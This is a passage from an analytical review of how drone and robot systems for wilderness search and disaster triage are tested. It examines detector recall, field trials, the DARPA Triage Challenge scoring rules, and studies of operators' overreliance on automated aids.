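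False alarms are the first problem in unfamiliar places. Venkat and Anjali set a standard detector's threshold to give one false alarm for every two HERIDAL photographs at one location. At new locations it gave 1.7 times as many, and in an earlier run 3.4 times as many. They then sent the detector's 16 best candidates from each photograph to a larger model on the ground to be rescored. Recall rose from 45% to 54%. False alarms fell on average but rose at about a third of the locations, so the fall could be chance. The remaining 0.64 false alarms per image would come to 77 a minute for a drone that processes two images a second, though many would be repeat detections of the same object, such as a rock.

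Detectors can miss people when the camera is too low as well as when it is too high. Venkat and Anjali filmed a person in red walking along a gravel trail and checked how often the walker was among the detector's 16 best candidates. From 117 metres, a detector trained on HERIDAL included the walker 92% of the time if it searched each frame in full-resolution tiles, but only 2% if it shrank the frame first to save computation. From 9 metres, the tiled version included the walker only 4% of the time, compared with 89% for a detector trained on everyday photographs. Ciccone and Ceruti also found that their model did better from 50 metres than from 10, and attributed this to the heights from which HERIDAL's photos were taken. A service that buys a detector for wide searches therefore cannot assume it will work when the pilot descends for a closer look.

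The worst results were for a motionless person in ordinary earth-toned clothes. When the person lay in the open, sat by a tree or lay half under the canopy, the best detector ranked them among its top 16 results in at most 7.5% of samples from 60 metres and above. When the same person wore a bright vest, it did so in up to 95% of samples from 60 metres and 100% from 90, but in no more than a third from 117. Venkat and Anjali filmed at one site on two afternoons, and height, pose and cover all changed from clip to clip, so the figures don't isolate the effect of being partly hidden. The low detection rate still matters because an injured hiker in a brown jacket is a common sort of missing person.

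Vinaykumar and Kamasani used optical models to add weather and smoke to existing photographs, then tested detectors on them. The table shows recall for three detectors at the most severe of three levels, with thresholds set on clear images.

| Simulated condition | Recall on HERIDAL | Recall on SARD |
|---|---|---|
| None (clear) | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Sun glare on water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
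| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0–6% | 78–86% |
| Camera shake | under 1% | 33–48% |

Simulated rain appears to do little harm on one dataset and severe harm on HERIDAL, mainly because of how the simulation works. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled the rain streaks to the width of the image. HERIDAL's images are much wider, but the people in them are about the same size in pixels, so the streaks are far longer relative to their bodies and hide them. A supplier's figure for rain means little without the image size and the size of the people in it. Recall also reflects only part of the harm from glare, because it doesn't count false alarms. On SARD, glare raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655 and reduced its precision from 97% to 51%.

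Tests on simulated images can also overstate how well a remedy works. The detectors that had found nobody in the darkest simulated images found 6 to 19% of the people in them after extra training on less severely darkened images. In real night photographs, one detector found 2 of 759 people before the same training and 4 after it.

Thermal cameras help find people in the dark or in dull clothing. Venkat and Anjali's standard detector, tested on whole HIT-UAV recordings kept out of training, found 54.5% of people with about one false alarm per seven images. But thermal cameras need a difference in temperature between a person and their surroundings. Nilsen notes that heavy clothing or a sleeping bag can hide a person's heat, that a dead body cools to match its surroundings, and that warm rocks and trees fill the picture on a cool night after a sunny day. *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly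 Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2026) illustrates the limits of thermal imagery with pictures from a 2025 search near Mekoryuk, Alaska. It proposes cameras that record many narrow bands of colour, which can tell a synthetic jacket from vegetation of the same shade.

The best result for finding people hidden by trees is from 2021. Venkat and Anjali describe the system, by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, which combines thermal images taken along a flight path to blur out the foliage and show the ground. In 17 field experiments, it found 38 of the 42 people under the trees and raised one false alarm on planned flight paths. The drone flew about 35 metres up, at walking pace or slower, and covered about 6 hectares in eight flights. The method works only if people keep still and are warmer than the ground. It could be suitable for searching a small wood again, but not for the first search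 of a mountainside.

Researchers have also begun to release pictures from real searches, as Manzini and Murphy had urged. In 2026 Nathan and colleagues published colour images that police had taken from about 300 metres above forest. According to Venkat and Anjali's summary, a recent supervised detector failed on these images, and fewer than 3.5% of reports from methods that look for unusual colours were correct.

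### Searches with people to find

Tests on labelled photographs cannot measure whether a drone would have photographed the person at all. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* describes a test of the whole search, in which Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues of the University of Rijeka sent drones over Učka mountain in Croatia in October 2024. The drones searched for 78 volunteers in three zones covering about 150 hectares of uneven limestone country with patches of low vegetation. To keep the volunteers spread out, the organisers had them look for 150 hidden markers.

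The drone's steering software relied on estimates of how likely the detector was to spot someone at each distance. Dumenčić and colleagues took these from an earlier trial with 28 people, in which recall was over 95% when each pixel covered less than 2.5 cm of ground and fell to 14% beyond 6 cm. As the drone flew, every visible point on the ground accumulated coverage, c, at a rate set by that recall. The chance that a person there remained undetected fell in proportion to e^(−c), the same exponential that Koopman used. Adding this up over the area gave a running prediction of the share of people found, and the drone headed for places where the most undetected people were likely to be.

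On the day, recall was much lower than the earlier trial had suggested:

| Ground covered by each pixel | Recall in the earlier trial | Recall in the three search missions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2.0 cm | 96% | 51–71% |
| 2.0–2.5 cm | 95% | 37–68% |

Dumenčić and colleagues point out that most people in the earlier trial had walked in a group along the same path, so the pictures were less varied. Fog and camera quality also made a large difference. Recall on the five flights ranged from 74% to 16%, and the lowest figure came from a camera with pictures so poor that people could barely find the volunteers in them either. The ground truth included only people the annotators could see, so a volunteer too blurred to label did not count as a miss, and the true recall was probably lower still. Many of the labelled people were also at the take-off point, where volunteers had gone to visit the pilots.

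Dumenčić and colleagues compared predicted with actual finds only on the first flight, because it was the only one where they could tell the volunteers apart well enough to count each person once. The two curves rose together over 23 minutes, with a correlation of 0.99. This correlation is weaker support than it sounds, because both curves are running totals, which can only go up, and it would be just as high if the detector had found half as many people as predicted at every moment. However, the plotted curves do rise by similar amounts, perhaps because a person who appears in several photographs gives the detector several chances. The experiment therefore offers some support for planning a search from measured recall, but only in one place and in the clearest conditions of the day. If every volunteer carried a GPS tracker, researchers repeating the experiment could count the people whom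 neither the software nor the annotators saw.

None of this shows whether a team with a drone searches better than one on foot. A 2018 trial tried to find out, using drones without detection software (Eyerman, Crispino and colleagues, 2018, *Drone Efficacy Study*). It randomly assigned experienced searchers in Ireland and Wales to teams with or without a drone. Teams had an hour to find a yellow and black rescue suit placed where a hiker might have fallen. The European Emergency Number Association ran the trial with a research firm and DJI, which makes drones.

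In 19 paired searches, the drone teams took about 20 minutes on average and the teams on foot about 23, a difference of 191 seconds. But the drone teams found the suit in 23 of 30 searches (77%), compared with 17 of 20 (85%) for the teams on foot. With so few searches, the true difference could be anything from 15 percentage points in favour of the drones to 29 against them. Eyerman and colleagues say the results varied too much to generalise. The searchers' comments help explain the misses. The drone teams had no agreed search method, some ran out of batteries, and they found the suit hard to see in bright sun. They also reported many false alarms, even though people, not software, were watching the video.

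Norwegian police began a trial in 2019 in which they often used drones in searches but rarely found anyone with them, with six finds before the national rollout in late 2022. Nilsen argues that a find requires an unobstructed line of sight and enough pixels on the person. A camera pointing straight down can show someone behind a boulder but not under a tree, while a slanted view may do the opposite. The police therefore tilt the camera so that the bottom of the picture shows the view straight down and the top shows the view ahead at about 60 degrees.

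This conflicts with Murphy and Manzini's advice to photograph from straight above, which they give because the detectors were trained on such pictures. The angles that give a human pilot the best chance of spotting someone may confuse the software. People also appear too small for it, since at the 100 metres that Nilsen recommends, a person's shoulders span only five or six pixels of a thermal image. A service that wants to add a detector to its usual flights would have to test it on video from those flights, or fly separately for the software.

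In 2023, after the rollout and training in the new methods, the Norwegian drones found 63 people, but nobody knows how many missing people they flew over without detecting them.

### When the reference labels disagree

Annotators usually agree on whether a clear photograph shows a person, but they agree less often on how badly a building is damaged. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared damage labels from drone and satellite images for 15,814 buildings hit by Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. The drone and satellite images were taken within a few days of each other and labelled on the same damage scale. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels indicated significantly less damage.

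A model that reproduced every satellite label would get a perfect score on a satellite benchmark, yet disagree with the drone labels on more than a quarter of these buildings. The drone images are more detailed, with pixels covering 2 to 5 cm against 30 to 80 cm for the satellites, but Manzini and colleagues had no reports from ground inspectors to check either set of labels against. Both kinds of image may also miss damage from floodwater inside a building. They found 11 public datasets for training damage models, all labelled from images alone. The largest comparison with ground inspections that they know of covered 830 buildings and classified each only as damaged or undamaged.

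After Hurricane Laura struck Lake Charles, Louisiana, officials relied on drone images instead of inspecting buildings on the ground. People, not software, mislabelled the damage, and repairable homes were demolished as a result. According to a 2024 National Academies study cited by Manzini and colleagues, the agencies involved then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

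## Staged mass-casualty exercises

Organisers of a staged disaster decide in advance who is hurt and how badly, so they can score how well software identifies injuries and judges urgency, as well as how well it finds people. The main example is the DARPA Triage Challenge, for which the University of Pennsylvania team built its robots. It began in November 2023 and had one main event a year until the finals in November 2026.

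The task became harder each year. In 2024, teams had 20 to 30 minutes to report injuries and vital signs but did not have to give the casualties' locations, according to DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*. In 2025, they also had to give locations. DARPA modelled that year's courses on an aircraft crash and a night ambush, and added smoke and darkness. For the finals, it split the context into four tests of separate skills, called gates, and a lane in which medics work with the machines.

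### How the organisers know the right answers

Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), actors and manikins display the simulated injuries. Actors have a real pulse and can walk, answer a robot's questions and get worse on cue. Manikins can lie under rubble, be missing a leg or represent the dead, whom DARPA defines as casualties who do not respond and have no detectable vital signs. If only manikins represent the dead, software may learn that anything cold and motionless is dead. It would then do well in the contest but might mistake an unconscious person on a freezing night for a dead one.

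To check locations, the organisers define a zone around each casualty with a radius of at least 2 metres. A report counts as a find if it is close enough to the zone and gives the right floor. Each report can match only one casualty, so software that merges two people lying side by side into one marker, as the Pennsylvania system could, gets credit for one and misses the other.

Actors cannot produce a specified pulse or breathing rate on demand, so both must be measured. DARPA compares each heart-rate estimate with the actor's true rate over the preceding ten seconds, and each breathing estimate with the true rate over the preceding minute. Its rules do not specify the instrument used to measure the true rates. The Pennsylvania team checked its heart-rate estimates against a chest-worn sensor.

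Urgency depends on written definitions based on what a robot could see or hear. Severe bleeding, for example, means blood that is oozing, squirting or pooling, or blood on at least four regions of the body. By this definition, a passenger soaked in his neighbour's blood is bleeding severely, but a man bleeding internally with no outward sign is not. The definition suits a contest because judges can apply it consistently and make-up artists can reproduce it. But a surgeon might still disagree with software that scored perfectly, because the score only measures agreement with the definition.

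### Gate 1: finding casualties

At Gate 1, drones and ground robots have 15 minutes to find as many casualties as they can. DARPA divides the run into five-second intervals. For each interval, it takes the number of casualties found so far and subtracts half the number of false alarms so far. It then adds up the results and divides by the total for a team that found everyone at the start:

score = 100 × Σ (Lᵢ − 0.5 × Kᵢ) / (C × T)

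Lᵢ is the number of casualties found by interval i, Kᵢ is the number of false alarms by then, C is the number of casualties on the course, and T is the number of intervals (180). A negative result becomes zero.

In a hypothetical exercise with 10 casualties, one found at minute 3 counts in the remaining 144 intervals, and one found at minute 9 counts in the remaining 72.

| System | Calculation | Score |
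|---|---|---|
| Finds 8 at minute 3 | 8 × 144 / 1,800 | 64 |
| Finds 8 at minute 3, with 2 false alarms | (8 − 1) × 144 / 1,800 | 56 |
| Finds all 10 at minute 9 | 10 × 72 / 1,800 | 40 |

The fast system wins easily even though it misses two people. The thorough system would have to find all ten by 5 minutes 24 seconds to match the fast system's 64 points.

Rewarding speed makes medical sense. DARPA defines life-threatening bleeding as bleeding that needs treatment within five minutes, so a find at minute 9 may come too late for the people who need it most. However, Gate 1 gives every casualty equal weight, and the two whom the fast system missed might be the ones bleeding to death. Different results can also produce the same score, since 64 could mean eight early finds or ten slightly later ones. A rescue service would want to know when the system found each casualty and how many it never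 found.

A false alarm loses half the points that a find at the same moment earns. The reporting threshold that maximizes the expected score is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), so a team should report a candidate only if it has at least a one in three chance of being a person. The right threshold was 2% for the service that judged a miss to be as bad as 49 wasted walks. A system tuned for Gate 1 would therefore hide many candidates that this service would want to check. DARPA also caps the number of casualties a team can report and doesn't reveal the cap beforehand, which gives teams another reason to hold back doubtful candidates. A service that buys a system from this contest should ask the supplier to reset the threshold and then test the system again.

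### Gates 2 to 4: triage, injuries and vital signs

At Gate 2, teams receive the casualties' positions in advance and have five minutes to put each person into one of five categories: urgent because of bleeding, urgent because of an airway or breathing problem, non-urgent and able to walk, non-urgent and unable to walk, or dead. Teams cannot revise an answer. A right answer earns more points the earlier the team gives it, a wrong answer loses half as many points as a right one would have earned, and a blank loses none.

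As at Gate 1, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is at least one in three. The gate penalizes all mistakes equally, however dangerous they are, so calling a bleeding man "non-urgent" carries the same penalty as wrongly saying that a person with a sprained ankle can walk. If two of ten casualties have severe bleeding, a system could miss both and still be 80% accurate.

Gate 3 gives no points for speed. A third of the score is for injuries, a third for alertness and a third for evacuation priority. To score injuries, DARPA divides the number of correct reports by the sum of correct reports, wrong reports and missed injuries. If a man's only wound is on his leg, and the software reports that wound and another on his head, it gets 50%. For the finals, DARPA scored open wounds, closed injuries and burns as a single type, so a robot that mistook a burnt leg for a broken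 one would lose no points.

Alertness covers the eyes, speech and movement, and robots can test it by talking to the casualty. Evacuation priority depends on alertness and the ability to walk:

| Priority | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Living casualties who neither move nor speak |
| 2 | Those whose movement and speech are both abnormal |
| 3 | Alert casualties who cannot walk |
| 4 | Those who can walk, and the dead |

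The scoring penalizes every wrong priority equally. A robot that reports an unresponsive but living woman as dead moves her from priority 1 to priority 4, yet receives the same penalty as if it had confused priorities 2 and 3. A service could instead weight each error by the harm it might do, or at least ask for a table comparing true and reported priorities.

The man bleeding from the thigh after the coach crash is awake but cannot stand. He would be urgent at Gate 2 but only priority 3 at Gate 3, because Gate 2 identifies who needs a medic now, while Gate 3 ranks casualties for evacuation, which normally follows treatment. A good score for evacuation priority is therefore no evidence that the software detects bleeding.

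Some casualties fit none of the four priorities, such as someone who moves normally when asked but talks in a confused way and cannot stand. Organisers can avoid casting such casualties, but medics may well meet them at a real crash.

At Gate 3, a blank priority gets the same score as a wrong one, so guessing can only help a team's score. This scoring rewards the kind of gap-filling that gave Rusiecki and colleagues' robot more correct entries but also more wrong ones. If DARPA scored those entries as it scores priorities, the extra wrong ones would not lower the robot's score.

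A robot may ask actors to keep still, and they comply for up to 30 seconds if they can. At Gate 4, a heart-rate estimate is correct if it is within 5 beats a minute of the true rate, and a breathing-rate estimate is correct if it is within 3 breaths a minute. These margins are fairly tight, but an estimate of 98 for a true pulse of 103 would pass, even though one proposed triage algorithm uses a pulse of 100 to separate "immediate" from "delayed".

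DARPA set a minimum standard for winning prize money at each gate. A team must find at least 60% of casualties at Gate 1, get at least 60% of categories right at Gate 2 and 60% of priorities right at Gate 3, and measure both vital signs correctly in at least three people at Gate 4. These standards are far too low to serve as safety thresholds. The map of the coach crash would meet the Gate 1 requirement for finds, even though it showed only six of the ten passengers.

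Team members are not allowed to mark people on an image, or to confirm or reject the triage categories and injuries that the software proposes. The gates therefore test the algorithms alone. A rescue service would probably want an operator to check the output, but the gate scores don't show how many errors the operator would catch.

### The lane with medics

In the medic lane, drones enter first and medics follow ten minutes into the run. The medics carry phones that show where the casualties are and how urgent each one is. Each casualty with a life-threatening injury has a preset time after which recovery is impossible. DARPA tracks the medics' positions and counts a casualty as treated if a medic arrives early enough. Five measures make up the score:

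| Weight | Measure |
|---|---|
| 20% | Share of dying casualties whom a medic reaches in time |
| 25% | How quickly the machines find casualties |
| 25% | How quickly the machines assign the right first triage category |
| 15% | Share of evacuation priorities that match the casualties' condition late in the run |
| 15% | Share of seats on the first evacuation vehicles that go to priority 1 casualties |

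A team gets another 15 points if its machines navigate without human control for at least 60% of the run, the same number it gets for reaching three-quarters of the dying casualties in time.

Suppose two teams score equally on the other four measures, and each course has 12 people who will die without treatment. Team A's medics reach all 12, which earns 20 points, but its pilots steer by hand for half the run. Team B's medics reach only four, which earns 6.7 points, but its machines steer themselves, and with the bonus for this it wins by almost two points. The bonus makes sense for an agency that wants to encourage autonomous machines, but a service that wants to know how many people the medics reached in time should look at that figure separately.

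### Results before the finals

DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for 2025 gives each team's points for its two runs. These are the seven teams that scored in both:

| Team | One run | Other run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron | 176 | 181 | 357 |
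| AIR TAGS | 33 | 110 | 143 |

Each run scores points for correctly identified injury components and loses points for wrong submissions. The score of 728 therefore doesn't show how many casualties DART missed or how many injuries it got wrong.

The ranking changed a great deal between the two runs, so one run was a poor guide to the other. DART, the team from the research organisation Battelle, came first in one and fourth in the other, while UAS-DTU came sixth and then second. Two runs are too few to tell whether the course or chance caused the change.

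Contest scores can also leave out the worst runs. According to DARPA's 2024 *Systems Competition* page, a team's final score that year was the average of its two best runs, so RoboScout, which scored 71, 37 and 75, finished with 73. In 2026, DARPA used the first two runs for the gate prizes, but in the medic-lane semi-finals it added the scores from each team's best day run and best night run. Dropping a bad run is fair to a team whose radio failed once, but a rescue service may learn the most from that run, because equipment will sometimes fail at real incidents.

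*UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*, published by the University of Maryland, reports that the 2025 event also included the first trial with US Army medics, a separate scenario open to only four teams. Maryland's RoboScout team gave the medics a phone app that tracked the casualties its drones had detected. The team also won an award for finding the most casualties in the main contest. It rehearses with its own staged disasters before each event. Its leader, Derek Paley, said that a system this complex can break in a great many ways.

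Finding people may be the most useful thing these systems do. According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, a Carnegie Mellon University team concluded from field tests and medics' feedback that simply locating the patients was a huge help. If that holds more widely, a system that detects injuries poorly could still be worth using, provided its reports make clear which assessments it cannot make reliably.

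### The 2026 finals

DARPA held the finals of its Triage Challenge from 5 to 13 November at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots. In the final scenario, a tornado had just hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties, according to *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026). Some were in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped over in cars, and others lay on the ground or walked around asking for help.

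Fabbretti (2026), in *Perros robot y drones capaces de detectar heridos ganan 1,5 millones*, reports that medics working with the machines found all the simulated casualties, while medics without them found about half. If the comparison was fair, this result would be strong evidence that the machines help. It would also be a marked change from earlier trials, such as the one in Ireland and Wales, where drone teams found the target slightly less often than teams on foot.

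It is unclear how fair the comparison was. Fabbretti does not say how many medics worked without the machines, how long they had or whether they searched the same course. The contest rules do not provide for an unassisted run, so the comparison probably took place outside the scored contest. The drones' ten-minute head start could also explain part of the gap, and they would have that advantage in a real emergency only if they reached the scene well before the medics. A better test would randomly assign medics to work with or without the machines on matched courses, and start the clock for both groups when the emergency call comes in.

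The perfect result may not have come from the tornado scenario. Fabbretti says that medics found everyone "during the tests" and describes the tornado as one of several scenarios. If the medics found all 54 casualties in that scenario and the finds were independent, the zero-miss formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate. The bound would apply to the medics and robots together, because medics may have found people the robots missed.

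The detections were probably not independent, because the same machines searched the same site in the same weather. If the 54 casualties were equivalent to only 20 independent trials, the upper bound would be 14%.

Picking the best run also makes a result look stronger than it is. The rules allowed for 18 runs in the medic lane, with 16 in the semi-finals and two in the championship. Suppose each run had 54 casualties and every team had a 5% chance of missing each one, independently. Any given run would have a 6% chance of being perfect, but the chance of at least one perfect run among the 18 would be 69%. To judge the systems, a service would need the number of misses in every run, including those of the losing teams.

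Fabbretti reports that the robots needed human supervision for about 40% of their runs. This probably refers to navigation, because the rules require every part of the triage software to work without human help. The figure also matches the limit on manual control for teams seeking the 15-point bonus. Pilots may have stepped in whenever it helped, up to that limit. If so, the 40% is a poor measure of how often the robots could not continue alone.

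### Errors that a contest score can hide

Two research teams have described their systems' errors in more detail than a contest score gives. The Pennsylvania team's heart-rate network, for example, tended to give a normal reading whatever the true rate. A system that always reported a pulse of 75 would be correct under Gate 4 for every actor whose pulse was between 70 and 80. If it also always reported 16 breaths a minute, it would be correct for anyone taking between 13 and 19. Many healthy adults at rest fall within both ranges, so a system that measured nothing could meet the benchmark of three people.

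DARPA makes this harder by including casualties with different levels of activity, some of whom should have a faster pulse. The overall score would then be low even if the system met the benchmark. Reporting accuracy separately for slow, normal and fast pulses is a more direct check. A system that always reports 75 beats per minute would get every fast pulse wrong, and those matter most for triage.

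The Pennsylvania team scored each kind of injury separately and found that its image models did poorly on severe bleeding. The Gate 3 injury score would not have shown this weakness, because it counts wounds by type and body region and does not include severe bleeding as a type.

Gates 2 to 4 would also catch few identity mix-ups like those Ahmad and colleagues saw with ATRACT, the British battlefield prototype. DARPA gives teams a list of casualty identities and positions before the run, which helps isolate the skill each gate is meant to test but removes one way a correct pulse reading can end up in the wrong person's record.

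ATRACT's worn sensors are part of the system being tested, so the ground truth has to come from a second instrument. If the same sensors supplied both the output and the reference, a slipped strap would make both wrong in the same way, and the test would record a success.

ATRACT's small test set is also a problem. The accuracies reported for its combined video-and-sensor models suggest that they were tested on only seven cases. If so, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 52% even for a model that got six right. Such a result shows that the idea is worth pursuing, but it shows little about how often the system would be wrong in the field.

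### How a real disaster differs

About 500 volunteers took part in the finals, wearing make-up and artificial blood. Real wounds may look different on camera, and the teams had plenty of practice with staged ones. DARPA ran workshops with scenes similar to the next event and supplied training data. Teams without DARPA funding could not use any other data from human subjects. RoboScout's software for evacuation priority does use information from actual trauma cases, according to Fabbretti. However, RoboScout also estimates heart rate from slight changes in skin colour as blood circulates. When someone has lost a lot of blood, the body sends less of it to the skin, so the signal may fade in the patients who most need help, and exercises with healthy volunteers cannot show whether it does.

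Researchers could test this part in a hospital emergency department by pointing the same camera at consenting patients, some with good circulation and some with poor, and checking its readings against a standard monitor. The lighting and distance would differ from those at a disaster site, but the patients would really be ill.

Actors are also more cooperative than frightened people. They know that the robots are coming and that DARPA requires ground robots to stay at least 2 metres away. A real casualty may not understand the language the robot speaks, may be deaf from an explosion, or may get up and run. In the contest, someone who ignores two spoken requests to move only because she is terrified could receive a lower alertness rating, and so a higher priority. Crowds also make assessment harder at a real crash, where relatives, passers-by and police officers walk among the injured. DARPA's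 support staff wear yellow vests and mostly stay in areas that teams know contain no casualties.

The site is easier to work in than many real ones. DARPA can delay runs in strong wind or heavy rain, and it guarantees a clear square metre just inside every doorway for a small drone to hover in. Drones fly no higher than 30 metres, so the results do not cover the 100-metre search flights that Nilsen recommends to the Norwegian police. Some conditions are still demanding, because teams get no internet connection and cannot move rubble or touch a casualty.

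The organisers of a staged disaster have a list of everyone to be found. DARPA ends a run early once the machines have reported on every casualty and left the course. When a tornado hits a real market, nobody has such a list, and a commander must decide when to stop searching a building and send the crews elsewhere. A contest could test whether the software helps with that decision by asking teams, at the end of each run, for the probability that someone remains in each building. Over many runs, the organisers would use their lists to check whether these probabilities were calibrated.

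A casualty's survival is also scripted, and depends only on whether a medic arrives before a preset time. A real patient might die despite prompt treatment, live without it, or reach a hospital with no free operating theatre. The medics' arrival times are real measurements, so if DARPA published them for every run, researchers could replace the preset times with survival estimates from hospital trauma records and check whether the same teams still ranked highest.

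## Experiments on how operators rely on the output

In these experiments, researchers ask people to judge scenes or patients with an aid that errs on certain trials. They compare these participants' mistakes with those of people who judge the same cases without the aid. The researchers choose the aid's errors in advance, whereas nobody at a real incident knows at the time which of the software's outputs are wrong.

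Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing something because the aid did not flag it, such as a casualty with no marker. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, such as a yellow icon for a man who is bleeding to death. Experiments need an unaided group because people also miss things without help. Suppose unaided searchers overlook 20% of a set of half-hidden people, and searchers using a detector that fails to mark those same people overlook 50%. The detector accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points.

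### Why average accuracy is not enough

Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, the operator's accuracy is:

accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × o

Here a is the share of outputs that are right, f is the share of right outputs that she follows, and o is the share of wrong outputs that she overrules. Two hypothetical medics show how the average can hide the difference:

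| | Follows right outputs (f) | Overrules wrong outputs (o) | Accuracy if the aid is 90% right | Accuracy if the aid is 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 100% | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Checks each output | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

These two medics would score the same in a trial on a clear day. In smoke, where the aid is right only 60% of the time, the first would make four times as many mistakes as the second if neither changed her habits. A supplier should therefore report f and o separately.

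Measuring o requires many errors from the aid, and an aid that is 90% right makes only ten in 100 decisions. Researchers usually plant more, often in 17% to 30% of decisions, which may make people warier than they would be of a system that seldom fails. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) cite evidence, with one exception, that people are more likely to go along with a more reliable aid when it fails.

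### Following a robot that had just failed

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it make mistakes. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. A hidden researcher steered a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, which led volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

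While the volunteers sat behind a closed door, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it fail minutes earlier. The zero-miss formula therefore puts the share of similar people who would refuse below about 11%. The team also ran variants with other volunteers, for a total of 42 people. Robinette told R&D World for *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of the 42 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Some people followed it even when it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

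In the main experiment, following the robot wasn't clearly a mistake, because the exit at the back was real and smoke was filling the way participants had come. The result shows that the robot's earlier failures did not stop people from following it, but not that they would follow it into danger. The dark room tested that more directly, but only 16 people took part across all the variants, and five of them did not follow the robot.

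Similar experiments on a screen gave the opposite result. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked online participants to escape from a virtual office maze under time pressure and let them choose whether to use a robot guide. Self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot guided people poorly, for example by stopping in a corner with no exit. People who reported less trust also tended to decline the robot's help.

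The maze players could decide calmly before each round whether to use the robot, whereas people in the hallway had an alarm ringing and a robot already pointing. The participants and the robot's mistakes also differed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Still, a service that uses a desktop trial to show that its crews will abandon a faulty system could easily be wrong about what they would do in smoke.

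### Reversing a correct judgement

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied how people respond to random advice from a robot. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, heard the robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

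| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement correct | 72% | 65% |
| Reversed it when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. A humanoid with facial expressions changed people's minds in 68% of disagreements, and a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box did so in 65%. A coloured icon on a medic's phone might therefore be just as persuasive. People also became about 16 points more confident, on a scale of 100, when the robot happened to agree with them, so an operator who feels surer after seeing the software's answer has not necessarily checked anything.

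However, switching was a reasonable choice for many participants. They couldn't look at the symbol again, their average confidence was only about 55%, and the online group rated the robot as more capable than themselves. They wrongly assumed that the robot was competent, and they couldn't discover the mistake because nobody told them which answers were right. Medics are in a similar position when they never learn what happened to a patient. But a medic can usually look at the casualty again, and participants who were more confident in their first answer more often kept it. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not particularly stressful and call for tests with people such as emergency medical staff.

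People may also defer less to advice about what to do. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a military field study, participants often doubted a robot's advice on moral dilemmas, and none described following it blindly. This evidence comes from participants' written accounts of their decisions, which may understate how much they deferred. Holbrook's participants might also have denied following advice blindly.

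### What markers do to unmarked people

Warden and colleagues asked 56 people to find a target among 48 objects in a room while wearing a headset. They searched either unaided or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the target, a small map, or a picture of the target. For one group, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture overall, but the most effective cue was also the one people followed most blindly when it was wrong.

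A simple model of search helps explain why good cues are risky. An unaided searcher looks at half of the n objects, on average, before reaching the target. Search therefore takes a + nT/2 seconds, where T is the time needed to reject one object and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. A perfect cue cuts this to a + T. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, one type of cue cut search time from 10 seconds to 5. The searcher saves time by skipping objects, which at a crash could include an unmarked casualty.

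Warden and colleagues also describe research with soldiers in which a headset cue was right 85% of the time. The cue helped more than a hand-held display when it was right, but did more harm when it pointed to something that was not a target. Soldiers with the headset cue detected fewer of the high-priority threats that it had not marked.

A good aid can help medical readers a great deal, and people may come to depend on it completely. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (2026), readers missed 211 of 1,550 lesions in video of the bowel without AI and 18 with it. But the software had already marked every lesion they recorded with AI, so the readers added nothing to its recall. This hardly matters when the software finds 99% of lesions. Venkat and Anjali's standard detector found 45% of people in mountain photographs, so operators who relied on it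 in the same way would miss more than half of them.

Users may not realise that they need to look for what the aid has missed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), many readers trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little and showed little concern about what it might overlook.

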